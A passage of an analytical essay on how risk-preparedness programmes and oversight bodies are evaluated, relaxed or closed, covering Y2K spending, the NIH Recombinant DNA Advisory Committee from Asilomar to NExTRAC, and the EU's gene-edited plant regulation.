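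Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. In October 1998 it passed a law that limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness. Many firms had been afraid to say anything to customers or competitors. After the law passed, some large telephone companies offered to share what they knew with smaller ones.

A few systems failed anyway. The Defense Department lost the use of one satellite intelligence system, which did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear warnings for aircraft stopped for about two hours at eight sites, which could have mattered in bad weather. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. So the bug was real, and the argument is about how much of the repair work was worth doing.

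### What it cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, and *Y2K Serendipity* (2002), Taunton's doctoral dissertation, give the main estimates of the total. Two of these estimates come from the market research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC).

| Estimate by | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $300–600 billion | $150–225 billion |
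| IDC | $320 billion | $134 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | $500 billion | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | About $100 billion |

A reasonable estimate of the worldwide cost is $300 billion to $500 billion, but none of these figures is firm. Estimators had no agreed method, and one common approach was to count the lines of code and allow a dollar for each. It is also unclear which costs to count. Many organisations used their Y2K budgets to buy equipment they would soon have needed anyway, and one Air Force unit replaced generators from 1948. But an Air Force manager complained that the official costs left out all the staff time that Y2K had taken from other projects.

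IDC also estimated that $70 billion was wasted worldwide, about 22 percent of its estimate of total spending, as Barton reported in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that this was like complaining about a wasted fire insurance premium because the house hadn't burned down. Logan is right that a quiet New Year doesn't prove the spending was foolish. But people can pay too much for insurance, and some of the evidence that they were overpaying for Y2K repairs was available before the New Year.

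### The places that did little

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted and that this was clear by mid-1999. He had made the same argument in newspaper columns at the time. The best part of his case is a comparison between organisations that prepared thoroughly and those that didn't.

Italy was reputed to be the least prepared of the rich countries. Its national Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the US and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Europe had no serious failures when the date changed, though an Australian government report later mentioned a minor error in Slovenia, where a magazine had printed the wrong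 date.

Surveys had shown that many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States were not ready, but they reported few problems in January 2000, as did schools that had done nothing to prepare. Many larger organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems were already dealing with the new date. Gartner expected 35 percent of all Y2K failures to occur in 1999, yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

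He would therefore have repaired in advance only the few systems that must never stop, such as an aircraft's navigation, and fixed the rest when they failed. Checking a system in advance is worthwhile only if the check costs less than the damage from a failure multiplied by the probability of that failure. In late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001 percent. If checking a chip cost $100, a failure rate of 2 percent would justify the check only if a failure would do more than $5,000 of damage (100 ÷ 0.02). At 0.001 percent, the damage would have to exceed $10 million (100 ÷ 0.00001).

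### The replies to Quiggin

Logan thought that countries such as Russia and Vietnam had escaped trouble because they depended less on technology. The Senate committee also pointed out that the United States had a quarter of the world's computers and that its systems were more complex and interconnected than most. Quiggin accepts lower dependence on technology as an explanation for very poor countries but calls it "absurd" for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that if the usual account of the bug were correct, the countries with the oldest mainframes should have had the worst trouble.

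The committee's other explanation was that late starters had borrowed the solution. They could use American diagnostic tools and learn from others' mistakes, and multinational companies had repaired their own foreign offices and pressed their hosts to do the same. The committee also suspected that outsiders had underestimated how much work these countries did in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin answers that borrowing is inconsistent with the claim that somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and that if it worked so well, Australia should have done it too.

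Finally, there may have been more failures than anyone heard about. Companies and governments had no reason to advertise their mistakes, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website even though reliable news services had found some. Many organisations had set their clocks back, which hid the fault and left the repair for later. The President's Council made a similar point about small firms, noting that over 70 percent of companies had experienced Y2K glitches before 2000 and that the public had noticed almost none. Quiggin takes this as evidence that fixing on failure worked, since firms could repair faults before anybody noticed.

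### What the comparison can show

The comparison is good evidence that countries that did much more than Italy prevented few additional failures the public would have noticed. It can't show what would have happened if no country had done anything, because Italy did repair critical systems and started after American companies had developed the tools. If every country had waited to borrow the tools, no one would have developed them. So Quiggin's answer about borrowing is convincing for Australia but much less so for the United States.

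The evidence from 1999 is also weaker than it looks. If critical failures happened independently and the expected number in 1999 was *m*, the probability of seeing none was e^(−*m*), or about 5 percent when *m* is 3. If 65 percent of failures were yet to come, as Gartner's figure implies, the expected number in 2000 could have been as high as 3 × 65 ÷ 35, or about 5.6, without making the absence of critical failures in 1999 very surprising. That upper figure rules out the collapse of civilisation, but a government might still worry about five or six critical failures. We also can't learn much about how a power station will behave from accounting software, and programmers had already repaired many of the systems that came through 1999.

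Small firms are a poor guide to some larger organisations. A shop can write out its bills by hand for a day, but a medical laboratory may not be able to wait, because samples perish, some tests are urgent, and a backlog would build up quickly. A software engineer who worked on systems for Australian pathology laboratories commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a retrospective essay written 25 years after the event, and said the team had found faults that would have affected services for millions of patients. Quiggin agrees that the work on such systems was a success, but objects to what happened elsewhere. At the time, he was on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, and the recommended checks extended to its microwave ovens.

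The repairs to critical systems were therefore probably justified, but much of the exhaustive checking of everything else was probably not. Nobody can say how much money went to each, because no government properly evaluated the work. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account of the programme was 17 pages long.

### Why the checking didn't stop

Like the officials in the swine flu programme, those handling Y2K had not decided what evidence would make them change course, and personal incentives made this worse. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for saving money but could take all the blame for a breakdown, while one who spent too much could always say afterwards that the spending had worked. Quiggin thinks lawsuits strengthened this bias towards spending in English-speaking countries, where a company that had knowingly left the bug alone would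 have been an easy target.

Congress tried to discourage such lawsuits with the Y2K Act of July 1999. The Act gave a defence to organisations that could document a reasonable effort to find and fix the fault. According to the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, another chapter of the Air Force study, Air Force leaders then told everyone to show "due diligence" but never defined it, so staff took it to mean doing everything possible. The Act thus gave people another reason to keep checking, although it was intended to reduce the fear of being sued.

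Some Air Force software managers tried to separate likely faults from unlikely ones, and one unit set up a review board to do this, but senior leaders would not accept any risk. Staff on one base spent months going through their inventory and checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000. Others spent days answering Pentagon questions about systems so minor that their users would have switched to pencil and paper if those systems had failed. By one Air Force agency's rough estimate, Y2K led to changes in up to half of the computer equipment but only 2 to 5 percent of the other items. This suggests that much of the work on cars, sprinklers and refrigerators achieved very little. The National Academies still consider the leaders' position reasonable, because the leaders saw a predictable threat that might have been highly disruptive and knew they would have to answer for any failure.

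### New York after 11 September

Even wasteful preparation could have been valuable if it helped with something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security*, last updated in 2004, supports the popular claim about New York. It reports that a number of public and private organisations named Y2K preparation as one of the main reasons they recovered quickly from the attacks. Y2K had led many of them to back up their data, arrange for staff to work from other places and improve their links with suppliers. These steps would plausibly have helped, since a plan for doing business without a computer is useful whatever puts the computer out of action.

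But the only support for this claim is one trade press article, and the study doesn't connect any of its detailed New York cases to Y2K.

| Organisation | What helped | Reason given for having it |
|---|---|---|
| New York Board of Trade | Backup trading floor in Queens | None |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | Full copy of its data in New Jersey | None |
| Blackwood Trading | Full copy of its data in Jersey City | Fear of terrorism or natural disaster |
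| Morgan Stanley | Evacuation drills | Bomb threats in 1991, bombing in 1993 |
| Many World Trade Center tenants | Disaster recovery plans | Bombing in 1993 |
| "A number of" unnamed organisations | Computer recovery plans | Y2K |

These cases show that backups were valuable. The Board of Trade, which had spent $1.75 million on its spare trading floor and tested it every month, was trading again the day after the attacks. Cantor Fitzgerald, which lost 733 employees, kept all its data. Both firms may have improved their systems because of Y2K, but Wall Street would probably have had good backups without it. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had given the building's tenants a more obvious reason to prepare. Financial companies also had to meet regulators' requirements, and spent 7 to 8 percent of their computing budgets on disaster recovery, compared with about 3 percent at an average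 company.

The telephone network is a less encouraging example. Falling steel and water disabled a single Verizon building near the World Trade Center that about 40 smaller carriers depended on. Some businesses had signed contracts with two telephone companies for safety, then discovered that both used the same switching office. A supplier could have truthfully certified that its equipment was ready for 2000 without mentioning whose building its lines ran through. The study has no example of a railway, tunnel or bus operator that used its Y2K plans.

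Some plans were also designed for the wrong disaster. Even well-prepared organisations had often assumed they could eventually return to their offices for equipment and paper files. The Congressional Research Service suggests that some may have thought their Y2K measures gave them enough protection, in which case the earlier success had made them a little complacent.

The claim about New York is therefore plausible but poorly documented. Better evidence would be a 1999 plan that staff demonstrably followed in 2001, or a comparison of neighbouring firms that had prepared for Y2K to different degrees.

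### What carried over elsewhere

Outside New York, the case for lasting value is strongest for the inventories. General Motors spent about $760 million on Y2K, and one of its directors called the resulting lists of equipment and software "an absolute gold mine" for cutting costs. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reused its map of how its systems fitted together, and the State Department said its contingency plans would work for any computer failure. These are the organisations' own accounts, and the GAO did not check the ones it collected from federal agencies.

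Research on companies is mixed. A 2006 article cited by the National Academies found that firms that had invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. That benefit may have come from buying new computers rather than from preparing for a disaster. Taunton sent a survey to about 250 organisations and found no statistically significant sign of unexpected benefits, although some companies had reported them. The survey provides little evidence about benefits that managers had planned from the start.

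The Air Force is the most closely studied case, and it made disappointing use of its year 2000 work afterward. Within months of the date change, researchers began interviewing the people who had done the work. Many managers thought their efforts would help protect computers from attack, but the National Academies found that "little formal effort" had gone into using the investment for this purpose.

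One reason was that Y2K didn't fit the existing categories. The Air Force's security programmes dealt with deliberate attacks by enemies, but the bug came from programmers trying to save space. Senior officers had learned from Y2K that a computer problem could be everybody's problem, yet they handed the protection of critical systems back to the communications staff, who faced the same struggles as before.

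The inventory would soon go out of date unless somebody paid to maintain it, and an enemy could use it as a list of targets. Security staff wanted to restrict access to it, but the managers who could have kept it current needed to share it.

Continuity plans were in poor shape before Y2K. Visitors to some bases could not find them, and many plans covered only how one unit would keep working, not the whole base. Air Force leaders made a real effort to connect these plans in 1999. The study recommends building on this work, but it made that recommendation after the deadline that had forced everyone to cooperate had passed.

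Civilian agencies had much the same problem. In September 2000, only months after the largest contingency-planning exercise in the government's history, audits found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies, including poor or missing continuity plans. Writing a plan for one fault on one date had evidently not given these agencies a lasting habit of planning.

### Closing on schedule

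The Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000, as its charter required. That leap day was one of the remaining dates on which computers might fail, and Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility went down for about ten hours. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up with United Nations help, was due to close the next day. The President's Council issued its final report in March. According to Quiggin, Y2K programmes that were supposed to continue for years shut down within months.

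The closures did little harm as far as the bug was concerned, since no major failures followed. The greater loss was in coordination, because for two years a single official with the president's support had been able to bring agencies, states and whole industries together. By September the GAO was warning that nobody had sustained this leadership. No successor was obvious, because 15 agencies shared the money for protecting critical infrastructure and nine congressional committees oversaw them. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had warned about the risk of quickly dismantling successful programmes and scattering the people who understood the systems.

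The government also lost its best chance to learn whether the money had been well spent. The Senate committee judged the effort justified in a report published on its last day, less than nine weeks after the date change. It was not the ideal judge, because it had just spent two years urging people to act, and after it closed nobody had the job of reviewing its conclusion.

There is still a good case for closing the Council on time. A permanent Y2K council would have needed a new purpose, and its staff would have had a strong incentive to find more dates to worry about. The fixed deadline also helped make the Council effective. The White House budget office told the GAO that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security, where the threats keep changing and the work has no end date. Koskinen's methods might not have worked nearly as well on a problem like that.

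Closing the bodies was probably right, but letting their most reusable work end with them was a mistake. A government can set an end date for a body and still decide who will maintain the inventories, test the continuity plans and keep the industry groups meeting. The GAO suggested a chief information officer for the whole federal government, who could have taken on some of this work. The budget office replied that its own officials could do the job, although they were already reviewing about 500 regulations and several thousand requests to collect information every year.

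## When the evidence changes: oversight of genetic engineering since 1974

The US government dismantled its Y2K bodies within about three months of the date they had prepared for. Its committee on genetic engineering lasted 45 years, although the fear that led to it had mostly faded within ten. It helped loosen its own rules and then took on a different problem. The European Union put its rules for modified organisms into legislation and is still correcting them.

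### Tumour genes in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some biologists suspected it might cause cancer in people. If the altered bacteria got into a laboratory worker, they might spread the virus's genes to other people. A worried colleague, Bob Pollack, telephoned Berg to ask why he was doing this (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). Berg dismissed the objection at first, but gave up the experiment a few months later.

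By 1973 other scientists had found a simpler way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The joined DNA is called recombinant DNA. Biologists who heard about the work at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into its safety, and the Academy set up a small committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the committee also used the letter to ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee. NIH did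 so in October, creating what became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who thought the benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance".

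The participants at Asilomar chose containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: scientists should make containment an essential part of designing an experiment, and should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants knew that their first estimates would be mostly intuition. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that they expected scientists to reassess the risks and the containment as knowledge grew. Asilomar was therefore an early example of planned adaptation, in which the people who adopt a rule commit to gathering evidence and revising the rule.

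### Two kinds of barrier

In June 1976, NIH published guidelines with four levels of physical containment, ranging from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks where staff showered before leaving. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been in laboratories for so long that it did badly in the human gut. EK2 required a strain weakened further, so that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive or pass on the new DNA in natural conditions. EK3 had the same standard but required tests in animals or people to confirm that the strain met it.

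The effects of the two barriers multiply. Suppose a technician spills a culture of a billion EK2 bacteria. About ten would survive in natural conditions (1 billion ÷ 100 million). If the laboratory also contains 99.9 percent of any spill, the expected number of survivors outside is 0.01. The guidelines therefore let researchers offset a weaker barrier with a stronger one. To copy random pieces of human or monkey DNA in *E. coli*, for instance, they could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory. NIH prohibited a few experiments, including the deliberate release of modified organisms.

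Every institution that took NIH money for this research also needed a local biosafety committee. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that these committees must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. NIH created the committees because of hypothetical germs, but most of them now also oversee dangerous work that NIH policy doesn't require them to cover, such as the storage of deadly pathogens.

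### How NIH relaxed the rules

Evidence began to appear within about three years. The most direct test was close to the experiment that Berg had abandoned. Scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The bacteria did not infect the mice.

NIH first made large revisions to its guidelines at the end of 1978. By early 1980 it allowed most experiments with K-12 at P1, the lowest containment level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. A biologist who might have needed an airlock to copy human DNA in 1976 could do it on an ordinary bench five years later. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* adds that NIH delegated more of the administration and cut duplicate reviews during this period.

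A lack of accidents would not have justified relaxing the guidelines this much, because the precautions themselves might have prevented accidents. A quiet New Year left the argument about Y2K unsettled for the same reason. The mouse experiment was better evidence because the scientists exposed the animals on purpose. Still, it tested only one virus in one weak bacterium, and NIH was right to move more slowly on other organisms. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, write that the original fears "appear to have been greatly overstated", but also note that NIH strengthened the guidelines in some areas while relaxing them in others.

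NIH could move this quickly partly because the guidelines were conditions attached to research grants. To change one, NIH published a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the RAC discussed it in public, and the NIH director made the decision. Changing a formal regulation would have required a justification that could survive a lawsuit, and changing a statute would have required another act of Congress. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA, but none passed. If one had passed and copied the 1976 containment levels, labs might have had to keep the airlocks for many more years.

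The legal form was probably only part of the reason. Many of the people who advised on the rules also had to work under them, so an unnecessary precaution annoyed someone who could get it changed. This helped correct mistakes, but it was also a conflict of interest, because the same people gained from loosening rules that were still needed. NIH at first restricted the RAC to experts in recombinant DNA, but soon added scientists from other fields and lay members, beginning with a professor of government and a professor of ethics, who later chaired the committee.

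Grant conditions also did not bind companies that took no NIH money, so NIH could not have punished one that refused to comply. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, these companies complied voluntarily. Doing so suited those that wanted to look careful to a nervous public.

### Human gene therapy

By 1982 the RAC was running out of work. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a presidential ethics commission's report, *Splicing Life*, suggested that the RAC review proposals for putting DNA into people. The RAC agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond. A working group recommended that it review the early stages of this research, and NIH published the plan in January 1984. The new purpose therefore came from outside the RAC, before there were many trials to review, which somewhat eases the worry that a body will invent problems in order to survive.

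Gene therapy posed a quite different danger. Doctors usually use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, and the main risk is to the patient, who is often very ill and may have no other treatment. It no longer mattered much whether the bacteria could survive in a sewer, and the containment levels were of little use. But NIH could keep the committee, with its mixed membership and public meetings.

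Wilson, a gene therapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, attended many of these meetings and recalled them in *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done* (2018). The RAC's members included scientists, doctors, ethicists, theologians and patient advocates. They reviewed each proposed trial in front of reporters, and the arguments could become theatrical. Patients and their families also spoke. The first trial the RAC approved began in September 1990, when doctors treated a young girl with an inherited immune deficiency.

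The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve every trial, but its discussions with researchers were confidential. Sometimes the RAC recommended one thing in public while the FDA recommended another in private. FDA staff who attended RAC meetings could not legally comment on those earlier discussions, so disagreements were hard to resolve and trials started late. In 1997 NIH ended the RAC's power to approve trials, though the committee could still review them and give advice.

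### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. In September 1999 he died after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The FDA, the university and the federal office that protects research volunteers investigated. Between them they found several shortcomings in the trial and significant gaps in its oversight.

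The RAC had approved this trial before it lost its power to do so. But the Institute of Medicine found that the committee had not known about aspects of the study that broke the rules, so the violations happened "despite RAC review". The committee read plans and questioned the people who wrote them, but it had no inspectors to check whether researchers in hospitals were following the plans.

Reviewing plans had suited the original problem fairly well. If a biologist said which DNA would go into which bacterium, and in what kind of room, the committee knew most of what it needed to estimate the risk. In a clinical trial, much more depends on what happens later, such as which patients the doctors accept and whether they stop when someone has a bad reaction. This may be a case of a general body keeping a habit it had learned from an earlier threat.

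Gelsinger's death nevertheless strengthened support for the committee, whose future had been in doubt for several years. This is understandable, since removing a layer of oversight right after a scandal would have looked terrible. But more public discussion of written plans would not necessarily have saved him. Better reporting of side effects and more inspections would have addressed what went wrong more directly.

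### From every trial to almost none

In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. By then hundreds of gene therapy trials had taken place, and the committee was choosing only about a fifth of new proposals for public review. The Institute of Medicine concluded that this review "no longer offers unique benefits except in special circumstances". It recommended public review only where other bodies could not do the job adequately and at least one of the following was true:

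- the trial would use a new gene, a new carrier or a new method of delivery in people for the first time;
- its safety evidence came from a new kind of laboratory or animal model that nobody had yet validated;
- the treatment might be toxic in ways that were not widely known, so that other regulators would struggle to assess it.

The NIH director could also send a trial for review if it raised serious social or ethical questions. The Institute of Medicine applied these criteria to recent cases. A trial for giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease in children, would still have gone to public review, because nobody had tested the gene or the route into the body before.

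One recommendation addressed the danger that an institution will perpetuate itself. The RAC had been choosing which trials it would review. Under the new plan, the NIH director would choose them after consulting the local boards, so the committee could no longer create its own workload.

NIH adopted the criteria in 2016, and after that only about 1 percent of trials qualified for review. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA proposed ending the reviews. NIH ended them in 2019 and gave the committee a new name and a broader job. The FDA still had to authorise each trial, and local boards still checked ethics and biosafety.

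### Was the job finished?

Wilson argued that the field had matured, that the FDA and the local boards could handle safety, and that the duplication was slowing useful treatments. He was hardly a neutral judge. He or his collaborators had presented to the RAC ten times, and he had led the institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, which his article does not mention. But he also identified a real loss, because the RAC's openness had given everyone early access to safety data that the FDA must keep secret. Many gene therapies use the same few viruses as carriers, so liver damage in one trial can indicate a risk in a dozen others. Companies were also publishing less of the research as it moved to them from universities.

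The Institute of Medicine had recommended that NIH keep registering every trial and collecting reports of harm in a database, so that people could spot patterns that no single research team would see. In 2019 NIH stopped both reviewing and registering new trials. Like the Y2K inventories, the information was useful beyond its original purpose, and NIH could have kept collecting it at a modest cost after the committee's reviews ended.

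Kahn and Mastroianni, in *Sunset on the RAC*, were also ready to "declare the victory". Both had served on the committee, and Kahn had also worked on the Institute of Medicine's study. They thought the RAC had done what special oversight should do: guide a risky new field until it became fairly predictable. But they complained that nobody had principles for deciding when a field had reached that point. They feared that if special oversight has no clear end, governments will be more reluctant to begin it the next time. Their argument suggests a useful answer to people who think early oversight always lasts too long, which is to set the conditions for ending it at the start. The RAC had no such conditions, and it took about 20 years of argument to end reviews that many researchers already thought redundant.

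The bioethicist Stephanie Cargill was less optimistic about the 2019 changes. Her example was transplanting animal organs into people, which raises questions about infection, consent and animal welfare that span the usual categories. Local boards often lack the expertise to answer them, and the FDA has no mandate to decide questions about values. The RAC had advised local boards on such questions, but its successor did not.

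Both sides can be right, since they are mostly talking about different things. The case for ending routine review of familiar treatments was strong, but the evidence that this did no harm is limited. The Institute of Medicine relied on comments from drug developers to show that Britain had already simplified its own system without making patients less safe.

### The last meeting of NExTRAC

The successor was the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC. It advised NIH on new biotechnologies in general and had no duty to review particular trials. On paper, this made it close to an ideal general-purpose body. It produced reports on gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population, and on the use of sensitive personal data in research. But it met only about twice a year, and it never took up animal organ transplants, although members had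 suggested them as a possible topic at their first meeting.

In May 2025 the NIH director emailed the members to say that the committee would close, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) confirms that they met on 29 September 2025, and this was their last meeting. But NIH had filed a new charter for the committee on 24 September, according to the committee's official page, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*. That charter lapses after two years unless NIH renews it, so the committee may exist on paper until September 2027.

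NExTRAC's charter puts its annual cost at $208,490, plus $212,369 for staff, or about $421,000 in all. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* counts 75 advisory committees that the US health department ended in 2025, about a quarter of the total, including 49 at NIH. NExTRAC probably ended as part of that general cut, not because anyone had concluded that there were no new biotechnologies left to discuss. The director said that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but did not make clear what they were.

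The drawback of institutions that are easy to change is that they are also easy to close. Because NIH did not need approval from Congress, it could relax its containment rules in the 1970s, but it could also close the committee by email.

### What Asilomar left out

The people at Asilomar mostly discussed accidents, and this was partly a choice. When Berg presented his plan at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people stayed up until midnight arguing over whether anyone should do such things at all. Many of the young Europeans had the Nazi period in mind and worried about the engineering and control of human beings. Berg would rather have discussed health hazards, and at Asilomar he largely could. The organisers could define the danger of an escaped microbe, estimate the risk and do something about it, but they could not do the same for concerns about the future of humanity.

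Other people soon raised questions that the scientists had left aside. In 1976, just as NIH issued its guidelines, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began to consider its own rules for laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect of the council's debate was to let people treat the hazards as a question of urban public health instead of national research policy.

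The most serious omission was deliberate misuse. Opening the conference for the organisers, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One of the working groups had written a statement the night before, suggesting that military use might be the greatest danger and asking for a treaty to prohibit it. The organisers left the statement out of the conclusions. When someone asked why, Baltimore said that participants had disagreed about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about the freedom of inquiry. Berg's compromise was to say that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available, which addressed accidents rather than deliberate misuse.

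The organisers had some excuse. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing germ weapons, came into force a month later, and a US arms control official told Baltimore that it covered new kinds of weapon too. The treaty's members confirmed in 1980 that these included weapons made with recombinant DNA. But the convention had no way to check that countries obeyed it. The Soviet Union had signed it, but had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA before the scientists met at Asilomar.

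A bolder statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet army, and containment does not help against someone who wants to release germs. But such a statement might have led the US government to think about misuse earlier. The government did not create a national advisory board on misuse until 2004, 29 years after Asilomar. Two events in 2001 prompted it. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even many vaccinated mice. Then, in the autumn, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that the government expand its existing review of recombinant DNA to cover seven kinds of experiments that could help someone make a weapon. It also proposed the new board,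 which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

The local biosafety committees therefore helped somewhat against misuse, because Fink's group could build on them. But their existence had not led anyone to look for the danger. A scientist could follow every containment rule and still publish a method useful to a terrorist, and for most of those 29 years no committee was responsible for checking for this.

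### Europe's law on modified organisms

Europe also started with guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European science bodies compared the NIH rules with a British set in 1976, and how one of them suggested letting each country choose. But in 1990 the European Community adopted a directive on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, and the EU replaced it with a similar one in 2001. The 2001 directive defines a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genes people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Companies need permission to plant or sell one.

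The directive made an exception for mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants. Farmers had grown such plants safely for decades. In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a gene-editing method that can change DNA at a chosen place. It can produce the same kind of small mutation as radiation, with far less disturbance to the rest of the plant. A French farmers' union and other groups argued in court that the exception did not cover the newer methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the directive applied to mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

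As a result, a breeder who produced a mutation with radiation could sell the seeds like any others, while one who made the identical change with CRISPR needed GMO authorisation. Laboratory tests cannot tell the two plants apart, so the rule was also hard to enforce. The directive regulated plants by technique, which had become a poor proxy for risk. In 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, concluded in a study that the legislation was not fit for regulating plants made with some of the new techniques.

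The dates in the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) and on the European Commission's website show that correcting it has been slow.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Court rules that gene-edited plants are GMOs |
| November 2019 | Member states ask the Commission for a study |
| April 2021 | Deadline for the study |
| 2023 | Commission proposes a new law |
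| December 2025 | Parliament and member states reach a provisional deal |
| 17 June 2026 | Parliament and member states adopt the Regulation |
| 16 July 2026 | The Regulation enters into force |
| 17 July 2028 | The Regulation begins to apply |

Ten years will have passed between the ruling and the new rules, whereas NIH made its first large revision after about two and a half years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because plants in a field are more likely to spread than bacteria in a flask. European shoppers have also disliked GMOs far more than Americans have, so even a government able to change the law quickly might not have wanted to. Still, the Commission had said by 2021 that the law no longer fitted the technology, and a body with NIH's freedom to revise its rules would have faced fewer delays in responding.

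The new Regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, and after an official check the EU will mostly treat them like ordinary plants. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GMO rules, with some adjustments. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1. Europe Sun's report on the Parliament's vote, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, describes this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic makeup.

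That is only partly true. A plant counts as one of the new plants only if it was made by changing DNA at a chosen place or by inserting DNA from a plant it could have been crossed with. A third technique invented in 2030 would fall outside this definition. The law also limits the size and number of changes. These limits are proxies too, but the Commission can now update them as science advances without a new law, which is an improvement. The Commission must also report on how the Regulation is working and then evaluate it, but the evaluation may come between five and ten years after the first plants are cleared.

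The correction does not extend to animals, fungi and microorganisms, which the EU left out because scientists knew less about them. The 2001 directive, as the court interpreted it in 2018, still applies to them. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of any route for edited farm animals or microorganisms among the reform's remaining limits.

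Opponents are meanwhile suing to overturn the part of EU law that has changed, the rules for edited plants. In September 2026 GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported two lawsuits. Slovakia has sued the Parliament and the member states in the Court of Justice, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others have brought a separate case in the General Court, the EU's lower court. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food, and its *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* gives the challengers' argument that edited plants can harm health, the environment and farms that avoid GMOs. According to the same article, European farmers have grown almost no modified crops so far because consumers and the market opposed them. The old law continues to apply to every edited plant until July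 2028.

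## When a different threat arrives: Britain's influenza plan and the US Epidemic Intelligence Service

At the start of 2020, Britain's only national pandemic strategy was for influenza. When a coronavirus caused a pandemic that year, the government dropped the strategy almost at once. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

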